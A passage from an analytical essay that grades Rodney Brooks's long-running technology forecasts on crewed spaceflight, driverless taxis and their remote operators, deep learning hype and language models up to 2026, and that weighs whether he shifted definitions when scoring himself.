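| Two tourists around the Moon, NET 2020 | Yes | Yes |

This forecaster scores two out of five, but the comparison overstates Brooks's skill. Two of the three misses concern what people were writing about deep learning, and they were already writing it in 2017, so nobody who had read the research papers or the press would have applied "nothing before 2020" to those two rows.

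The comparison is fairer if it covers only the three spaceflights, where Brooks gets three right and the other forecaster two. Brooks deserves credit for publicly contradicting the companies' own schedules with his two NET forecasts, but distrusting every company schedule would have worked just as well. His whole lead comes from the private flight, where he had to judge that one much-delayed project would finally succeed within the year, which it did with 18 days to spare.

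## What became of the marks and the open forecasts by 2026

### Crews in orbit and the trip around the Moon

After the first scorecard, two BY dates for crewed launches on a US rocket were still open. SpaceX met the first, BY 2021. One of its crew capsules exploded in a ground test in April 2019, but on 30 May 2020 it launched the NASA astronauts Bob Behnken and Doug Hurley to the International Space Station. Brooks noted that this was later than SpaceX had predicted but inside his own window. This result is stronger evidence of his forecasting skill than most of his green dates, because the launch could have come too early or too late for his window, and the official schedule of 2018 fell outside it.

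Boeing missed the second, BY 2022. Its Starliner capsule reached the wrong orbit in an uncrewed test in December 2019, valve problems stopped a repeat test in August 2021, and the repeat succeeded in May 2022. Brooks (2023) therefore gave himself his first blue in January 2023, by which time he had 14 green dates and one red. Boeing launched two astronauts, Barry Wilmore and Sunita Williams, in June 2024, about a year and a half after the deadline. Brooks later gave the delay as three years, which is too long. The capsule returned without the astronauts because of technical problems, and they waited about nine extra months for seats on a SpaceX flight. Brooks remarked that everyone had assumed the companies could also bring people back, but his forecast covered only the launch.

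The customer for the Moon trip, the Japanese billionaire Yusaku Maezawa, got tired of waiting for Starship and cancelled in 2024. Brooks's forecast of NET 2020 was therefore correct, although the trip never happened. He does not seem to have expected a cancellation. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022), he was still working out whether SpaceX could fit in enough test flights before 2023.

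### Whether a driverless taxi service started before 2022

The forecast for the first driverless taxi service (NET 2022) has caused much more argument. During 2019 Waymo began carrying passengers in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, with nobody at the wheel. Brooks did not count this because Waymo monitored the cars remotely, Chandler was only the 84th largest city in the country, Waymo accepted only riders it had already approved, and the cars did not run in the rain. The last reason contradicts his own forecast, which allowed "restrictions on weather and time of day".

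In October 2020 Waymo opened the service to the public, which removed the objection about approved riders. If the service counts, it came more than a year before the earliest date in the forecast. Asked in January 2021 whether it counted, Brooks answered "No, not, no." The news story that announced a fully driverless taxi also mentioned remote overseers, and Waymo would not say directly that one overseer watched more than one car. Brooks then listed questions for reporters, including whether a remote person could take over "in any way", even just by telling the car to stop. Excluding services that allow this would rule out far more of them than his 2019 condition that nobody should be operating the car remotely.

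A year later Brooks marked the forecast correct, because the event "still didn't happen in any meaningful way, even in Chandler". He pointed to constant contact with staff at base, rescue vehicles that brought a human driver when a car got stuck, and too few rides to do anything but lose money.

The copying error that changed this forecast's date from NET 2022 to NET 2021 first appears in the same post. It looks accidental. Brooks had not called the forecast in January 2021, when a NET 2021 date would have come due. The error also doesn't affect the dispute, since a service that opened in October 2020 would be too early for either date.

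Brooks did not always apply his condition about remote operators. In May 2022 he took three rides in San Francisco with Cruise, which was owned by General Motors, and called the service "truly driverless". It had about 32 cars and ran late at night in good weather. He changed his mind in January 2024, after Cruise admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time. Brooks (2025) reprints the comment in which he wrote "THIS IS NOT DRIVERLESS" and assumed the same of Waymo unless the company clearly stated otherwise. The Cruise service did not contradict the forecast, because it started after the forecast's date.

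### What the remote staff do

The definition began to matter more in January 2025. Waymo had provided 4 million rides in 2024, and Brooks conceded that its San Francisco service "looks and feels like" a taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points. He had dated such a service NET 2032, so it had come eight years early. He put the date in his new category, "hemming and hawing", rather than colouring it red. His reasons were that there were people in the loop and that the cars would stop in fewer places than a human driver would, so one might drop him half a block from home in the rain.

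Brooks says the remote staff give a car advice that overrides some of its software's decisions, such as to change lanes to pass a truck that is not going to move, but they do not steer or use the pedals. He thinks he saw this happen in November 2025 on the street where he lives. An empty Waymo kept trying to squeeze past a delivery truck with a long load sticking out, and he kept walking toward the car to make it back off. After the third attempt, the car sat still for a while, turned partway around, paused again and drove off uphill. He inferred that someone had chosen a spot for it to drive to and that the software had planned how to get there.

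Waymo describes the help as a form of checking. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and stationary Waymos blocked busy junctions. Three days later the company said in a statement, which Brooks quotes at length, that its cars treat dark lights as four-way stops but "may occasionally request a confirmation check". The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog that delayed some replies. Waymo said it had set up the checks out of caution in its early days and was now updating the software to make cars proceed more decisively in a power cut.

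Both sides can cite this episode. The software already had the right rule for a dark traffic light, and the staff were confirming a decision, not driving. But the taxis blocked the streets when too few staff were available to answer their requests.

The companies do not advertise how often the cars need help on a normal day, so the rate is unclear. Brooks gave it as once every one to two miles in January 2025 and once every few miles a year later, but he presented both figures as reported or believed and named no source. He now calls the intervention rate the key measure for the industry because it will determine whether the taxis make money. Besides the remote staff, Brooks counts customer agents in the workforce, along with gig workers who earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

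### Did Brooks move the goalposts?

Critics on Hacker News have accused Brooks of changing the definition, and the 2018 list gives them some support. In it, Brooks wrote that "actual unoccupied cars" had just appeared on public roads, and he contrasted driverless operation with hiring human drivers. He did not mention people watching from an office. When a reader told him about delivery robots whose remote operators take over in difficult situations, such as road crossings, Brooks did not object to the operators. He worried only about customers who could not carry a parcel up their front steps. By July 2026 he was citing the remote operator as one reason such robots fall far short of autonomous delivery.

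Brooks's defence is that in 2018 a self-driving car meant one that would go wherever it was told with no further human input. He argues that this was the whole commercial attraction, since a taxi without a driver would be radically cheaper to run, and remote staff reduce the saving. This is a fair account of what the companies were promising, but it fits the wording of his own table less well, because a reader in 2018 could easily have taken "driverless" to mean that nobody was in the driver's seat.

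Fortunately, the choice of definition changes the verdict on only some of the taxi forecasts.

| Forecast | If an empty driver's seat is enough | If remote help rules a service out |
|---|---|---|
| First service in a major US city, NET 2022 | Red if the Phoenix suburbs count as a major city, otherwise green | Green |
| Ten major cities, NET 2025 | Green | Green |
| 50 of the 100 biggest cities, NET 2028 | Almost certainly green | Almost certainly green |
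| Free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major city, NET 2032 | Red, unless the limits on stopping places disqualify Waymo | Open until 2032 |

Brooks's green mark for NET 2022 is reasonable on the original wording, even without the condition about remote operators. The 2018 list already required a major city and a sustainable business, and a small service in the suburbs of Phoenix hardly met either requirement.

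NET 2032 is much harder to defend. San Francisco is a major city, and 4 million rides in a year are more than a demonstration. Stopping half a block away is also closer to ordinary taxi service than to the marked, bus-like stops of the earlier forecast. Brooks could still argue that Waymo has not proved it can make money. If neither that argument nor the one about remote staff is accepted, the date is red, and it would be his biggest error on the pessimistic side.

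Brooks's treatment of the date is confusing. In July 2026 he counted nine car forecasts as still open, a total that is correct only if NET 2032 is already closed. He also wrote that in such cases "I do want to claim accuracy in my predictions". But he cannot yet claim this date as correct. If Waymo's service is the event he forecast, it came before 2032 and the date was wrong. If it is not, the event could still happen before 2032, so the date should stay open. In the same post he agreed to count services with remote operators towards the 50 cities in another forecast, but he did not explain why he held this one to a stricter standard.

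The 50-city forecast looks likely to hold. Waymo was in five cities at the end of 2025 and had promised five more for 2026, which Brooks expected it to manage. It would then need to add another 40 in 2027 to reach 50. Waymo also had problems with its existing service. It pulled its cars from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and on 4 July its cars contributed to hours of traffic jams in San Francisco.

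### Deep learning and the "next big thing"

Brooks forecast that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over. In January 2020 he thought Axios and WIRED were getting close. A year later he wrote "So we are there", citing as his main evidence an article in The Economist headlined "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in". That judgement is too generous, because a method can have limits without its era being over, and Brooks admitted in the same comment that hype was still the main subject of AI stories. On this evidence a strict grader would colour the date blue.

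The 2020 date was wrong even if Brooks meant only the hype around deep learning, as he told a commenter in 2018. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model built with deep learning, came out in 2020, and press coverage of it was so excited that Brooks wrote a long rant in response. In 2018 he had also told the commenter, whom he addressed as Yann, that within a few years there would be "a new poster child" for the power of AI. He suggested measuring this by whether applicants to the top graduate schools mentioned the new thing more often than deep learning.

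The reply to Yann is more useful for the forecast of the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning (NET 2023 BY 2027). Brooks changed his mind about it several times. In January 2022 his candidates included transformers, the network design behind today's language models. He complained that all the candidates derived from deep learning, and said that if nothing else came along he would "probably have to give myself a bad grade on this prediction". In January 2023, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, he saw more promise in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with older symbolic methods, and thought that large language models "may find a niche". In January 2024 he decided that large language models were clearly the next big thing and had been since 2023.

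Large language models are deep learning, so Brooks should give himself the bad grade by the standard of January 2022, though he did well by the standard of his reply to Yann. Chatbots became the new poster child, and he had also said in 2018 that the next big thing would come from work already in print. *Attention Is All You Need* had introduced transformers in June 2017. The reply deserves more weight because he wrote it years before he could know which reading would favor him. Even so, few readers would look in the comments under a blog post for the meaning of "beyond deep learning".

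The disagreement affects only the BY 2027 date, which is green if language models count and otherwise stays open until the end of 2027. NET 2023 is green on both readings, though only narrowly if language models count, because ChatGPT was already widely known in December 2022. Brooks admits that he was lucky with that date.

Brooks may have been too hard on himself over conversational agents. He had forecast one that "carries long term context" and avoids recognisable patterns, with deployed systems in "2025". In January 2024 he granted that ChatGPT had met the second condition, but it had no lasting memory beyond the text of the current conversation. In January 2026 Brooks concluded that he had been too optimistic. (This suggests that he read the unlabelled 2025 as a BY date, since a NET date cannot fail because a system is late.)

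By then, however, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all given their assistants memory functions. ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations since April 2025. Such functions typically store notes or retrieve old exchanges and add them to the text the model reads, without changing the model itself. Brooks wanted more: a memory of episodes, probably continuous updating of the model, and an agent that talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds". None of that is in the 2018 wording, so a grader going by the wording alone could reasonably say that the deployed systems arrived on time.

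### Seven early calls and the end of the tables

In July 2026 Brooks retired the three long tables because the remaining dates were getting sparse. He will keep writing his yearly reviews and will revisit each forecast when its date comes up. Before retiring the tables, he judged seven more forecasts before their dates came up. He marked six as correct and one, the BY 2026 date for frequent suborbital tourist flights, as too optimistic.

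Most of the six are safe. Electric cars made up less than 8.5% of US car sales in 2025, for example, so they will not reach 30% before 2027. The most doubtful is the forecast of "regular paying customer orbital flights" no earlier than (NET) 2027. The company Axiom flew customers to the International Space Station once a year from 2022 to 2025, and in January 2026 Brooks described it as "steady at one flight a year". He discounts these flights because most of the passengers were astronauts from countries without their own rockets, and because Axiom has no flight in 2026. But governments can be paying customers, and four flights in four years could fairly be called regular.

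Since the Moon trip, Brooks has regularly graded forecasts before their dates. The most extreme case is the hyperloop, which he had marked NIML. He called that forecast correct in January 2024, 26 years early, because no operating company was still working on the idea. He is very probably right, but a new company could still try.

Brooks counts 19 remaining forecasts, none with a date before 2030 and five of them NIML. He judged seven other forecasts before their dates arrived. Two of these concerned robots that physically help elderly people and robots that carry parcels indoors, and he considered both NET 2028 dates safe because nobody had convincingly demonstrated either. He thinks his dates of 2030 and 2035 for robots that can get around almost any home may also be too optimistic, since no laboratory has yet shown one that can.
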